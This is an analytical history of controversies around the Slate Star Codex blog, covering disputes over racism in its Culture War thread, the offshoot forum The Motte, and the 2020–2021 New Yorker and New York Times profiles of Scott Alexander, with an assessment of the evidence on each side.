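Someone had also complained of blatant bias against transgender people, so he counted the mentions of the word "transgender" in three weeks of threads. He found five, none of them hostile. That is surprisingly few for a discussion that received thousands of comments a week on such subjects. He may have missed people who wrote "trans", or searched only the comments that Reddit shows before a reader clicks for more.

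Even a perfect survey of participants would only partly answer the question, because one side's share of the participants can differ from its share of the comments. If a thread has 51 left-wingers and 49 right-wingers, and each right-winger comments twice as often as each left-winger, the right will write 98 comments for every 51 from the left, or about 66% of the total.

Votes can further skew readers' impressions of the thread. Reddit's users vote comments up or down, and readers who sort by "top" see the most popular first. Many voters never write anything. If they lean to one side, the comments a casual visitor reads will too, regardless of the balance of the whole thread. Alexander suggested that people who sorted the thread differently had come away with different impressions.

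"Sad anon", a commenter on Aaronson's post who had argued in the thread for more than two years, pointed out that most of the thread's comments expressed no strong view about anything. A test for racism would therefore have to sample the comments about race. Sad anon said that in those comments, white nationalists got heavy upvotes and their opponents got downvotes.

Sad anon linked to two examples and admitted picking them for effect. One was a calm defence of white nationalism that received praise and hardly any argument. The other urged violence against the left, claiming that the left wanted to kill its opponents, and the replies that objected were outnumbered. Judging by its URL, the defence of white nationalism came from a separate discussion on r/slatestarcodex, not the Culture War thread. It is therefore poor evidence about the thread, but it suggests that the moderators had not managed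 to confine such views to the thread.

Independent analysis is scarce. Two of Aaronson's commenters cited a reader's breakdown of the blog's 2018 survey, in which right-wingers outnumbered left-wingers among frequent commenters. Alexander's figures could not show this kind of gap between people and comments, but the breakdown covers the blog's own comment section, not the Culture War thread. Another commenter cited an unofficial poll of the subreddit that used the Political Compass, an online quiz, and whose results leaned left. Sad anon objected that the quiz puts nearly everybody on the libertarian left.

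The largest count also covers only blog comments. For Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an anonymous reader collected about 1.8 million comments from Slate Star Codex and its successor. About 9% contained a word from a list of sensitive terms such as "feminism", "immigration" or "race", a slight overestimate because the search for "trans" also caught "transport". The comments' toxicity, as scored by a program, fell steadily over the Slate Star Codex years.

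That result doesn't rebut the critics, who were complaining about courteous racism. The program scores mainly for insults, threats and profanity, so a polite case for an ethnically pure state could pass easily. It also missed some insults. A comment by nydwracu, the blogger who had objected to Sandifer's book, used "retarded" as a slur and scored close to zero, and Alexander had made it a comment of the week.

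Nobody seems to have published a count of the thread itself that factors in how often people commented and how others voted, so the remaining evidence is testimony. Sad anon described calmly rebutting racists until the other liberals drifted away and left too few to carry on. "We lost that debate", Sad anon wrote, because the racists had more people and unlimited time. Another former participant described the same few people returning each week with the same studies, while anyone who called them white nationalists risked a ban. Both were describing how a rule about manners had put them at a disadvantage.

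Aaronson replied that he had spent some hours in the thread and found that other users had calmly answered the appalling comments about half the time. He wondered whether unhappy readers had gone looking for whatever would upset them, as he had done with SneerClub. Alexander similarly thought that most of the complaints he heard came from Bay Area liberals who had never before been in a room with many right-wingers.

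Both explanations may be true of some people, but they are a poor fit for Sad anon, who had stayed for two years and liked the blog enough to keep reading it. The former participants had also read far more of the thread than either man. But people who left unhappy had the most reason to comment on Aaronson's post, and those who had enjoyed the arguments about race and won them politely did not comment to say so. The thread was most likely mixed in membership and hostile to Trump, with a minority of hereditarians who cared more than anyone else about one subject and usually outlasted the people who disagreed.

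### What a host answers for

Alexander's main defence, in his farewell to the thread, did not depend on the exact numbers. He argued that moderators can easily delete spam, slurs and abuse, but are then left with people who argue civilly for terrible things. He imagined a commenter on the New York Times site who favours paedophilia, is never rude, and posts a long manifesto under every article about sexual minorities. A fair moderator has no rule for removing him, and everyone who dislikes the Times has an incentive to quote him. Even if his views make up only 1% of the comments, they will be all that outsiders hear about and eventually all that they associate with the newspaper. If the editors ban him, their enemies will move on to the next most offensive opinion, until only praise for the authorities remains.

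He said this happened to him in stages. People first said that the thread was full of neo-Nazis, then that the subreddit was, then that everyone who read the blog was a neo-Nazi, and finally that Alexander, who is Jewish and lost distant relatives in the Holocaust, was one too. In one example he gave, a light-hearted post about how mathematicians eat corn did well on a mathematics subreddit until somebody said it came from a neo-Nazi site. Readers then stopped discussing the post and argued about whether linking to the blog was ever acceptable.

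The argument explains well why a forum's reputation can be much worse than its average comment, but it is less convincing about where banning leads. Plenty of forums exclude advocates of paedophilia or racial separation and still have vigorous political arguments, so moderators can evidently ban some views and stop there. The 1% figure also described an imaginary newspaper, whereas 7% of the thread's surveyed participants called themselves alt-right. If they commented at the average rate, a weekly thread of 4,000 comments would contain about 280 from them.

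Critics replied that a host is responsible for what a forum reliably attracts. Aaronson had argued that nobody accuses the executives of Reddit or YouTube of agreeing with the racists who use their sites. A commenter who had joined SneerClub answered that those sites are platforms open to anyone, while r/slatestarcodex was a community with a name, a shared culture and a person at the centre, and that communities should meet a higher standard. Most large sites also ban open white nationalists, so the few civil forums that accept them get far more than their share. Alexander knew this, and had once joked that a refuge with a rule against witch-hunts would end up with a few principled libertarians and a great many witches.

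Alexander's share of this responsibility is harder to judge. He did not own the subreddit and could not have closed the thread on his own authority, but he was its best-known figure, and the moderators eventually acted when he asked them to. Sad anon's complaint was narrower and probably fairer than most. Sad anon mainly blamed him for telling his large audience that the thread was balanced when he had hardly read it, and did not much blame him for giving racists a platform.

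### The harassment and the vote

Alexander's account of how the thread closed is mostly about what people did to him. Strangers wrote to him on Twitter to shame him for what they called his Nazism. Others replied to anyone who shared his posts, asking how they could link to such a site. Some discovered his surname and posted it, and a few told him they knew it. People wrote to his friends telling them to drop him, and somebody offered money for information that would discredit him. One person called the clinic where he worked, pretended to be a patient and tried to get him fired.

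Alexander named nobody and left out links to avoid encouraging the people responsible, and he acknowledged that this made his story harder to prove. Other evidence supports parts of it. SneerClub existed, and the "left-wing wiki" he said had collected his most offensive remarks must be RationalWiki. Alexander is the only source for the call to the clinic. He was careful not to overstate the damage. He kept his job, friends and readers, and he wrote that some of the hostility came from his "own bad opinions" and bad judgment, not from the thread.

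But the attacks contributed to what he called a nervous breakdown. He kept working but otherwise avoided all human contact for a couple of weeks. Friends were telling him that the thread was bad for him and for them. Aaronson was among those who urged him to separate it from his name.

Another of his reasons concerned AI. He had recently come to think that the blog could contribute to "really important things", and listed AI, effective charity and meta-science (research into how well science works). He thought this would be harder in the middle of a harassment campaign. He also reported that people had threatened to use his bad reputation to discredit the communities he belonged to and the causes he cared about most. He did not say which causes, or whether anyone had carried out the threat, so this is evidence only that he feared for them. Still, by the autumn of 2018 the best-known popular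 writer on AI risk was treating his reputation as a risk to the work.

Around October 2018, Alexander asked some of the moderators about moving the thread to a forum unconnected with the blog. The first few he approached agreed. One taught at a college and had nothing to do with the thread, but feared for his job as long as the subreddit hosted it. The moderators closest to the thread strongly opposed the move. They said that nothing else like it existed, that most of the comments were harmless, and that giving in would reward the harassers. Alexander respected these arguments, but less than he might have in better health. The leading moderators and others with a stake in the matter voted five to four to drop the thread. Working out the details took another three months, and the thread closed in early 2019.

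Three moderators who had wanted to keep the Culture War thread created a new subreddit, r/TheMotte, to continue it. Alexander advertised r/TheMotte in his farewell post as a "final middle-finger" to those responsible for the closure. He hoped the attention would make it bigger than ever, while SneerClub declared victory.

Aaronson thought everyone should be pleased, since the discussion continued and Alexander's enemies had lost their best weapon. One of his commenters disagreed, saying that Alexander was now helping a community grow while giving up any chance of curbing its worst members. The move was a sensible way to protect Alexander's reputation, but it did nothing to address the concern that the thread spread racist ideas, a concern also reflected in the later claim that the blog served as a gateway to the far right.

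### The Motte

The new forum took its name from an argumentative trick described by the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that is easy to defend. The image is of a medieval lord who lived in the pleasant but exposed bailey and withdrew to the motte, a stone keep on a mound, when attacked. r/TheMotte told its members to stay in the motte at all times, and described itself as a place to test ideas "in a court of people who don't all share the same biases". Within a week its main thread had 4,243 comments.

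The Motte stayed on Reddit for about three and a half years, then moved to its own website in the autumn of 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 244*, Alexander attributed the move to "censorship worries". The weekly thread had 1,766 comments by then, which he took as a sign that the move was going well.

In *Community fission*, a set of slides for a 2025 class, Reagle quoted the explanation of The Motte's founder, who posts as ZorbaTHut. ZorbaTHut said Reddit had removed a comment for discussing the meaning of different kinds of parentheses, presumably including the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names. It is unclear from the quotation whether the comment explained the practice or engaged in it, which would make a difference.

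Reagle taught his students about The Motte alongside other groups that had left Reddit, including r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump's supporters, and two women's forums. He asked them whether Reddit, and society, were better off with these groups elsewhere. There is some evidence about The_Donald, where researchers found that users became more active and more toxic after they moved. Reagle gave no similar finding for The Motte, and the two forums were already very different, so The Motte may not have changed in the same way.

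The fullest evidence of what The Motte became is an argument among its members in early 2023 over the accuracy of a critical "postmortem" of the forum posted on r/slatestarcodex. One member feared that the forum was turning into a "den of witches". This member thought that people obsessed with a single subject had spent a thousand hours preparing their side of it, and that ordinary visitors could not match them. Those visitors would get tired and leave, which would make the remaining members more extreme on average and drive out the next most moderate. Sad anon had described much the same process four years earlier.

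A member who denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers to exterminate Jews then joined the discussion and argued at great length. Several others answered him, as defenders of open debate say a forum should, and with more knowledge than most forums would have had. One cited the minutes of the Wannsee Conference, where Nazi officials discussed the "Final Solution" in 1942, and another went through what happened to the Jews of the Łódź ghetto. A third told him that no one was fooled about his purpose and that his repetitions were boring. But his opponents complained that he ignored their rebuttals and would make the same claims again elsewhere, and one weary member proposed a quota on posts about Jews.

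Two of the denier's remarks help the critics' case. He said The Motte was practically the only place of its kind that permitted such arguments, which would explain why he was there. He also expected that allowing them would lower the forum's standing among Slate Star Codex readers. He didn't mind, and thought the moderators cared more about open discussion than status.

Other members rejected the postmortem. A self-described centrist did not find The Motte an echo chamber, and another member said well-argued left-wing positions did well there. A third thought it had been "pretty bad" in 2020 and early 2021 but had improved once people tired of arguing about COVID-19 and Trump. Several dismissed the criticism as the grievances of banned users or as SneerClub's work. On the treatment of women, one member recalled a series of posts about whether women were really conscious, and another replied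 that those had been among his favourites.

Another member of The Motte agreed that quality had fallen but blamed the newcomers' habits more than their politics. In this member's account, more people were arriving with fringe opinions, often right-wing ones, and had not learned the old custom of stating an opponent's case fairly before attacking it. They refused to change their views when challenged with evidence. The member was sympathetic to the forum and regretted its decline, and the account supports the critics on how the forum was changing, if not on why.

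The community also split along political lines. According to members in *Thought this would be useful*, a discussion on The Motte, a group that disliked its politics founded a separate subreddit, TheSchism, after a quarrel connected with Kyle Rittenhouse, a teenager who shot three people during unrest in Wisconsin in 2020. On the other side politically was r/CultureWarRoundup, where one member of The Motte reported going to say the "mean things" that The Motte's moderators would not allow. Because people who disliked The Motte's tone and people who found it too polite could both go elsewhere, its membership changed between 2018 and 2023, which makes it difficult to judge the original thread by its descendants.

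The Motte was still active in the spring of 2026. Its *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 30, 2026* opens with a notice stating that engaging with opponents is worthwhile, but that such arguments produce a lot of anger and little understanding, and that deeply entrenched people rarely change their minds.

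## The New Yorker and New York Times profiles, 2020 to 2021

Until 2020, most critics of Slate Star Codex were essayists, wiki editors and forum members who already knew the rationalist community. That changed when Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, began working on an article about the blog. By February 2021, both the New Yorker and the Times had profiled it for general readers, most of whom had probably never heard of it.

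### The surname

Metz got the idea for the profile from a reader of the blog. Alexander expected a mostly positive piece, partly about how the blog had been ahead of the news on the coronavirus. Aaronson, who knew Metz from his reporting on quantum computing, spent many hours helping him and urged reluctant rationalists to talk to him. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) recalled Metz saying that the community's early warnings about the virus had helped draw him to the subject.

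Metz had also worked out Alexander's surname and intended to print it. Alexander objected that psychiatrists are supposed to reveal little about themselves to their patients, who should not be able to read their doctor's daily thoughts on everything. He had also received some death threats. Metz told him that the paper's policy was to name people.

It was never clear what the Times's anonymity policy required. Jackson's New Statesman article *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?* (2020) examined the paper's published rules, which editors had tightened in 2016. The rules treated anonymity as "a last resort" for newsworthy information that the Times could not otherwise print. But they were mainly meant for unnamed sources commenting on somebody else's affairs, and Alexander was the subject of the story. Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander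 privately to explain the paper's standards and, by his later account, gave four different explanations.

In his 2024 conversation with ZMD, Metz defended the decision, saying that Alexander was influential and his name was obvious. Metz had found it in less than five minutes. He said the Times withholds facts when somebody is in real danger, such as in a war zone. He also said that any conflict with the ethics of psychiatry was Alexander's problem, since Alexander had chosen to become a popular blogger.

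The five-minute search could lead someone who knew the blog to Alexander's name, but he was afraid that patients and employers who already knew his name might find the blog. He had deliberately left old material online under his full name so that casual searchers would find that first. An article in the Times would have ended this protection at once.

Alexander later came to think he had overstated the importance of his anonymity. In January 2021 he wrote that the people threatening him were probably harmless, that he could have found another job, and that anonymity had mostly let him feel "safe and comfortable". He felt bad about this, as if he had recruited his readers under false pretences. But he still thought that the paper should have to justify naming a person, rather than the person having to prove that being named would ruin him.

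Will Wilkinson, a commentator who had followed the rationalists since their beginnings, argued that newspapers should use real names by default and make exceptions for the vulnerable, because people who write under their own names have to consider how their words affect others. He added that a binding right to a pseudonym would mean punishing anyone who revealed a true fact. That would be a strong objection to a law, but Alexander was asking only for a revival of the early internet's custom against exposing people.

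### The deletion and the petition

In late June 2020, Alexander deleted the blog after giving the Times about a day's warning. He asked readers to write politely to Metz's editor, and hundreds or thousands did. He later apologised, because he had assumed that a Times editor would have staff to sort her mail. About 7,500 people signed a petition, *dontdoxscottalexander.com*, that asked the Times only to respect his request about his name. Ben Pace and Rob Bensinger were among its organisers, and Paul Graham and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed early. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how this related to effective altruism, another member guessed that Alexander had brought in about a tenth of the movement's recent recruits.

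Some people protesting to defend Alexander's privacy were rude. Metz later wrote that he and his editor woke to a torrent of online abuse, and that readers of the blog had put Metz's address and phone number on Twitter. People hostile to Alexander were also posting his surname there.

The blog's politics were not yet the main subject of the coverage. The Desk's *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow anonymity* (2020) presented Slate Star Codex as a niche science blog with devoted readers. Jackson was more guarded, warning that the blog was "not uncontroversial", that its commenters gave more offence than its author, and that nearly everything the public knew about the planned article came from Alexander. He saw no good reason to print Alexander's real name but wanted to hear the Times's side first.

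The Times said nothing more in public. According to Alexander, in the week after the deletion the paper switched from interviewing people sympathetic to him to asking leading questions of people who hated him. Contacts in the news business told him this might be innocent, because the reporter might have assumed he had something to hide, or might have spoken to friendly sources first in the hope of getting an interview with him. In an update that the SSC Podcast (2020) carried in September, he wrote that he had heard nothing from the paper, but that it had asked an acquaintance of his for an interview the month before.

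By then he was preparing to live without a pseudonym. He left his job, partly because people were calling his employers to get him fired. The newsletter company Substack persuaded him he could earn a decent income from writing, and he started a low-cost psychiatric practice. When he returned in January 2021 under his own name, he told readers that their conspiracy theories about the Times were false. He believed the paper had dropped the article, and wrote that he had "no remaining beef" with it.

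### The New Yorker profile

The New Yorker had published its own account in July 2020, while the blog was still offline. Lewis-Kraus (2020), in *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley’s War Against the Media*, described how Alexander became "a mascot and martyr" for people with a grievance against the press. Lewis-Kraus, who had written for the Times Magazine, found it ludicrous that anybody in charge there would order an attack on a niche blogger. He explained that stories come out of casual contact between curious reporters and overworked editors. In his telling, the rationalists saw a sinister pattern in a series of accidents, despite their study of cognitive bias. He wrote that Graham, the investor Balaji Srinivasan and others then used the affair to attack everyone who decides what may be said in public.

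Many rationalists thought the New Yorker profile was fair, though not flattering. The economist David Friedman, a regular commenter on the blog, called it "perceptive" and "reasonably fair" in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, and noted that it left out Scott Alexander's surname. ZMD told Metz that he and the people he talked to thought the New Yorker had treated them much better than the Times later did. Tanner Greer, who writes the blog The Scholar's Stage, observed in *The Framers and the Framed* that the profile had provoked no wave of angry posts, and he thought this was because Lewis-Kraus had researched it well.

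It probably helped that Lewis-Kraus mostly criticised public behaviour, so readers could compare his account with what they had seen and did not have to infer anyone's hidden beliefs. It probably also helped that he was harder on Alexander's allies than on Alexander. Aaronson liked that Lewis-Kraus quoted Alexander at enough length for readers to hear the humour and self-doubt in his writing, which Aaronson thought the Times never did.

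The reception counts against the idea that rationalists simply can't bear criticism from journalists. But it isn't conclusive, because the New Yorker had already given them what they were petitioning the Times for, and its writer, unlike Metz, was not involved in the dispute. Metz told ZMD that he did not think the New Yorker had been fair to his point of view.

### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space"

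The Times published Metz's article on 13 February 2021, a few weeks after Alexander revealed his own name. It began with the blog's modest design, its "erudite, funny, strange and astoundingly verbose" style, and Friedman's praise for the range of people who argued there civilly. Metz then wrote that the voices "also included white supremacists and neo-fascists". Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* (2021), by Robby Soave, objected that this claim appeared less than a quarter of the way in, as though it were among the most important facts about the blog.

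The sentence was true. By Alexander's own account, neo-reactionaries and a few people with worse views took part in his forums. But readers could not learn from it how many there were, or whether they commented on the blog's posts or wrote on the separate boards. Metz had given the coronavirus as a reason for his interest, but it was missing from the story. Aaronson thought this mattered because readers who knew that the rationalists had been right about a recent danger might have taken their more distant worries more seriously.

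Aaronson complained that the article insinuated bad motives throughout without stating anything false. For example, Metz wrote that when he approached Siskind to discuss the blog, "it vanished". Aaronson thought this wording suited a con man better than a doctor who had told everyone why he was deleting his site.

### Charles Murray

Two consecutive sentences caused the most anger. In the first, Metz wrote that Alexander had once "aligned himself with Charles Murray", who connected race with IQ in *The Bell Curve*. In the second, he wrote that Alexander had pointed out elsewhere that Murray believes Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

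The first post dates from May 2016, according to the show notes for *Patrons Only*, a podcast episode on the dispute. RationalWiki had also used this post, which is about poverty, to portray the two men as allies. In it, Alexander doubted that a 55-year-old truck driver in Kentucky could learn to write software, and he agreed with Murray that a guaranteed income would help such people more than retraining. In his *Statement on New York Times Article*, published soon after Metz's piece, Alexander complained that the paper had paired his agreement with Murray about poverty with a separate remark about Murray's offensive views on race, implying that he shared those views. He called this "a weirdly brazen type of falsehood".

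Each sentence is accurate on its own, so "falsehood" is not quite the right word. But Metz identified Murray by his work on race and IQ when reporting the alignment, and a reader who did not follow the link would naturally conclude that the two men agreed about race. The post is about heredity and class, not race. Alexander's description of the shared position as "unrelated" still goes slightly too far in the other direction. He declined to attribute all class differences to heredity, which leaves room for heredity to explain some of them, and Aaronson called the position "hereditarian leftism".

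Matthew Yglesias found the choice of evidence strange for another reason. He pointed out in *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, on his newsletter Slow Boring, that Alexander had published controversial opinions about race that Metz could have quoted directly. His example was a calculation about the Black Lives Matter campaign on Twitter. Alexander had assumed, very generously, that the campaign would stop all police harm to unarmed black people for twenty years and so save 2,000 lives. Divided among five million participants, that came to 1/2,500 of a life each, the same as a one-dollar donation to a malaria charity would save. Readers could find this callous or clarifying, but quoting it would have let them judge something Alexander had said.

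In 2024 ZMD raised the objection with Metz, calling the passage "a pretty sleazy guilt-by-association attempt". Metz answered that what he wrote was true and open to different interpretations. He said that Alexander and the community often discussed race and IQ, in print and in private, with much "dancing around", and that a lot of the reporting behind the story did not appear in it.

This defends Metz's conclusion but not the evidence he gave for it. If he had better grounds for thinking that Alexander shared some of Murray's views on race, he should have cited those instead of the poverty post, because readers couldn't weigh reporting that he left out. A private email that Alexander wrote in 2014, which became public soon after the article, bears much more directly on what he believed, but the post Metz cited was still about truck drivers.

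### Women in technology

Like RationalWiki, Metz connected Alexander with James Damore's Google memo, through a reader on Reddit who had noticed that it resembled Alexander's post "Gender Imbalances Are Mostly Not Due To Offensive Attitudes". Metz wrote that the memo blamed the gender gap on "biological differences, not anything else". Soave, following the journalist Jesse Singal, pointed out that Damore had hedged, writing for instance that such differences "may in part explain" the gap. Aaronson found no false statements in Metz's article, but this was one. It misstates Damore's opinions, however, and affects Alexander only by association.

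Alexander replied that he had never thought women were less able, and quoted an earlier post in which he reported "no average gender difference in ability". He argued that high-school computer science classes are roughly 80% male, as are the big technology companies, so girls must be turning away from the subject long before any company could refuse to hire them. He added that the Times itself had praised the studies he relied on.

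Elizabeth Spiers, a co-founder of the gossip site Gawker and a former editor of the New York Observer, thought his explanation stopped too early. In *My New Band Is* she objected that his phrase about women losing interest made it sound as if they had just got bored. She wrote that girls face pressure from their peers, see few role models and face worse consequences for failing, which is a serious handicap in a subject people learn by failing repeatedly.

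The two arguments are more compatible than either writer made them sound. If the classes and the companies are both 80% male, hiring is unlikely to be the main source of the gap. But that figure doesn't show whether companies treat the women they hire fairly, or why the classes are 80% male. Spiers's account of discouragement fits it as well as any theory about inborn interests. Metz left all of this out. He told readers that Alexander had written something like Damore's memo, and he made the memo sound cruder than it was.

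In a related sentence, Metz wrote that Alexander had described some feminists as "something close to Voldemort", the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander answered that he had meant a particular group who taunted people until they became suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed out the line and asked people to stop quoting it out of context. He had still written it, and Metz did specify "some feminists", but a fair report would have mentioned that Alexander had withdrawn the line years earlier. The published part of Metz's conversation with ZMD does not discuss either passage.

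### The blog's reach in Silicon Valley

Metz justified the article by the blog's importance to the technology industry and called the blog "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche". Sam Altman had told him it was essential reading among "the people inventing the future". Metz also named Graham, who had endorsed the blog, and Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, who read it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz followed it on Twitter.

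On his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith estimated what share of the San Francisco Bay Area's technology workers could be regular readers of Slate Star Codex. He put the total number of these workers at about 387,000. Alexander's 2020 reader survey had drawn about 8,000 responses, so Smith assumed that the blog had four times as many regular readers, or 32,000, and that all of them worked in Bay Area technology. They would still be only 8.3% of the industry there. But only about 40% of the survey's respondents worked with computers. Applying that share to Smith's 32,000 readers gives 12,800 people, or 3.3%, and many of them must have lived elsewhere.

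The multiplier of four is a guess, but it would have to be far off for the blog to be essential reading for ordinary programmers. The calculation is less useful for judging the blog's influence on the industry's leaders. The blog could matter a lot if a few dozen founders and investors read it closely, even though they would barely affect a count of employees, and Smith granted that Altman and Graham were great admirers. Spiers, who defended the Times, likewise thought the blog influential only in "a small but powerful corner" of the industry. Metz had good evidence about particular readers, but it didn't support his inference about the psyche of a whole region.

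It is also unclear what those readers took from the blog. Smith cited figures showing that internet companies and their staff had given 92% of their 2020 political donations to Democrats, and a study in which technology founders were more suspicious of regulation and unions than other Democrats but scored lower on racial resentment. The donations give no sign that Slate Star Codex had been spreading right-wing ideas through the industry for years. The post that influential people discuss in the OpenAI emails is about AI.

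Yglesias reduced the article to a bad syllogism: important people in Silicon Valley read the blog, the blog contains views on race and gender that progressives dislike, so Silicon Valley is racist and sexist. He added that the columnists Ross Douthat and Ezra Klein also read it, yet nobody was drawing conclusions about newspapers. The article's focus on technology missed how widely the blog was read by people who write about ideas.

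Metz had one strong piece of original reporting, about Srinivasan, an investor who was never part of the blog. After the news site TechCrunch published a 2013 article on links between neoreactionaries, rationalists and Silicon Valley, Srinivasan emailed Curtis Yarvin that it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter" (the Dark Enlightenment is another name for neoreaction). Boing Boing called Metz's article "a mess" but considered its larger thesis serious, and thought Metz had buried the email under a tenuous story about a psychiatrist.

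The email is evidence that at least one prominent investor was on close terms with neoreaction's main writer. It does not involve Alexander. In his reply, he wrote that he had met Peter Thiel once, at a party, where they spoke for about two sentences, and that he had never met the other right-wing figures Metz named. He had published 30,000 words condemning one of those others. He added that he was a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden and, as far as he could remember, for Elizabeth Warren in the primary.

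### The gateway claim

A more serious charge underlay these separate points, that reading the blog or its forums moves people towards the far right. The night after the article appeared, Aaronson decided that its real thesis was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed in a sense, because if you teach people to think for themselves, some of them will think bad things. But he also believed that rationalism could lead people away from such beliefs. Alexander had talked some readers out of voting for Trump, which Aaronson thought he could do because he treated right-wing views with more charity than they might deserve. Aaronson had told Metz this, but none of it appeared in the article.

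Before publication, Metz had discussed the gateway claim with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and a rationalist. He wrote that she felt it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters, and that she told him to "somehow prove statistically which side was right". Piper remembered the conversation differently. She told ZMD she had said that she was not a great fan of journalism that finds one person on each side and stops, because reporters should work out what is true. She had suggested that Metz check the claim against the blog's annual reader survey, surveys of other populations, or traffic to right-wing sites.

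Metz insisted in 2024 that his paraphrase was accurate. He said he had checked everything with Piper by telephone before publication and that she complained only afterwards. Her account makes her sound much more reasonable than his does, but the two accounts are similar in substance, since she did want him to settle the question with data. They mainly disagreed about what a reporter owes the reader. Metz thought his job was to give every side its due, including those who saw a "slippery slope", while Piper thought a reporter should check whether factual claims are true.

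Piper had the better case on this claim because it is about cause and effect. The public can't learn whether such a claim is true from two quotations, one from a worried critic and one from a satisfied reader. Some of her tests were better than others, though, and the easiest could not have settled the question.

Asterisk's *Rat Traps* reports that in the 2024 survey of Astral Codex Ten's readers, about 35% called themselves liberal, 30% social democratic and 20% libertarian, leaving about 15% for all other positions. These results refute the idea that the readership is mostly on the far right. The survey figures Smith used in 2021 covered only the number of readers and their jobs. A reader survey shows what readers believe at one moment, so it provides almost no evidence of whether the blog changed anyone.

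Suppose a survey of 1,000 readers finds 50 on the far right. That result could come about in at least three ways. Perhaps all 50 held those views when they arrived, in which case the blog attracted them but converted nobody. Perhaps only 10 did, and the blog converted 40 of the other 990, or about 4%, which would make it a gateway to the far right. Or perhaps 80 arrived on the far right and 30 of them became more moderate, in which case the blog led people away from the far right.

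Readers who leave make the problem worse. A reader who moves to the far right may lose patience with a blog whose author votes for Democrats and leave before the next survey. A liberal who tires of arguing about race may also leave, as some participants in the Culture War thread did, making the remaining readers look more right-wing although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing new readers with long-standing ones does not solve this, because the long-standing group includes only those who stayed.

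Piper's second suggestion, surveys of other populations, would provide a comparison group. But if the blog's readers were more right-wing than other young men in technical jobs, that could still be because the blog attracts right-wing people. Her third suggestion, web traffic, would be better evidence if the data showed the order in which each person visited sites. It would be some evidence for a gateway if a person began reading far-right sites six months after finding Slate Star Codex, but not if they had already been reading them for a year. Even then, the person might be visiting those sites out of curiosity or to argue.

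A proper test of whether the blog moved readers to the right would question new readers about their politics on arrival and again a year or two later, with an effort to reach those who had stopped reading. It would compare them with similar people who never read the blog, because some Americans were moving to the right in these years anyway. An easier version could use public Reddit histories to follow accounts from their first comment on r/slatestarcodex and count how many later appeared on far-right boards, compared with accounts of the same age and interests that had never commented there. This would miss the many readers who never comment, but critics have usually worried least about them.

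Metz's article had no evidence of this kind, and neither did the replies to it. Aaronson's accounts of readers who gave up on Trump are anecdotes, and so are the stories of readers who drifted rightwards. Smith could fairly write that he had seen no evidence of Nazi ideas taking root among the rationalists, but hardly anyone had looked in a way that could have found it. A small effect is entirely possible. If the blog had 32,000 regular readers and moved 1% of them to the far right, that would be 320 people, enough to keep a forum active but far too few to show up in a survey of the industry.

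### The argument among journalists

The many writers who responded in February 2021 were often answering different questions. Greer counted at least seven: whether it was right to print the name, whether the article misrepresented the blog, why it did so if it did, what journalists and their subjects may do to each other, whether the fault lay with the Times or with American journalism, whether technology executives simply expect flattery, and whether new West Coast institutions should replace the old East Coast ones. Some people had an interest in treating these questions as one. Srinivasan, for example, would have liked the wrong done to Alexander to prove that the old press deserved to fall. But a person can think both that Alexander expected too much privacy and that reporters are biased against technology.

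Greer was involved in the dispute himself, having helped organise a petition that he later merged with the main one. He thought printing Alexander's full name was indefensible. In his view, nobody can properly be both a psychiatrist and the centre of an online following, and Alexander should have been free to decide when to give up one of those roles. He also thought the article misrepresented its subject, but he called the theory that the Times had set out to hurt Alexander "silly and conspiratorial".

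Alexander had just endorsed a version of that theory. He wrote that people "in the know" had warned him that the Times would punish him for embarrassing it. He believed that the article was retaliation and that the reporter had probably been pressured into it. This was a large change from January, when he had told readers that nobody at the Times had borne him ill will, at least at first. The only important new fact since then was the article itself. Even Yglesias, who thought the article was terrible, found the retaliation theory too conspiratorial.

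Spiers argued that the theory overstated the blog's importance. She wrote that most people at the Times had never heard of it, and that the reporter was probably busy with half a dozen other stories and his own life. In seventeen years in journalism, she had seen an editor commission a deliberately negative piece only once, for a small celebrity gossip item at a tabloid. She argued that people new to press coverage notice only the unwelcome parts and mistake them for malice. She conceded that the article had not captured the blog's depth, which she blamed on the article's length.

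Wilkinson defended Metz by asking readers to imagine a reporter who proposes an ordinary article, sees its subject delete his own website, and then finds that strangers have published the reporter's home address. Wilkinson argued that any competent journalist would wonder what the subject was so afraid of. He thought Alexander feared that his patients and employers would connect him with his posts on race, feminism and neoreaction. In Wilkinson's view, Metz was right to describe those posts, even if doing so looked like a smear, because they explained why Alexander had deleted the site.

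This explains better than Spiers's version how an admiring story about masks became a critical one about politics, since a reporter in that position was not indifferent to his subject. But it is a guess about Alexander's motives. He gave his professional reasons on the day he deleted the blog, and his fear dated from the failed job interview of the early 2010s, before he had written any of the posts in question. Still, he had received calls to his clinic and threats over the Culture War thread, so he had reason to know which posts an enemy would show his employers. He may well have feared the exposure of those posts as well as the professional consequences he cited.

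Greer offered a third explanation, which did not require anyone to have a motive. He argued that reporters cannot print everything and must choose a frame, and that a reporter who has learned to see internet subcultures as breeding grounds for harassment will see the next one that way too. He thought the Times made this worse, and quoted a former editor's recollection that reporters there had to find stories to match a narrative planned in advance. In Greer's view, the paper's narrative by 2021 was about what worsens racial and gender inequality. However, the former editor was describing his own experience from 2004 onwards, and Metz's story began with a different frame, so if a fixed narrative decided the outcome, it did so only late in the story's development.

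Soave went furthest in the other direction and saw the Times as an old gatekeeper that resented its new rivals. Eric Newcomer, a journalist who covers start-ups, was much calmer. He wrote in *Weekend reading* that he agreed with both Yglesias and Smith, and he saw little conflict between them and the Times article. His view is easier to understand given how little Metz asserted outright. A reader could accept nearly all of Metz's sentences individually and would find an accusation only by considering what they implied together.

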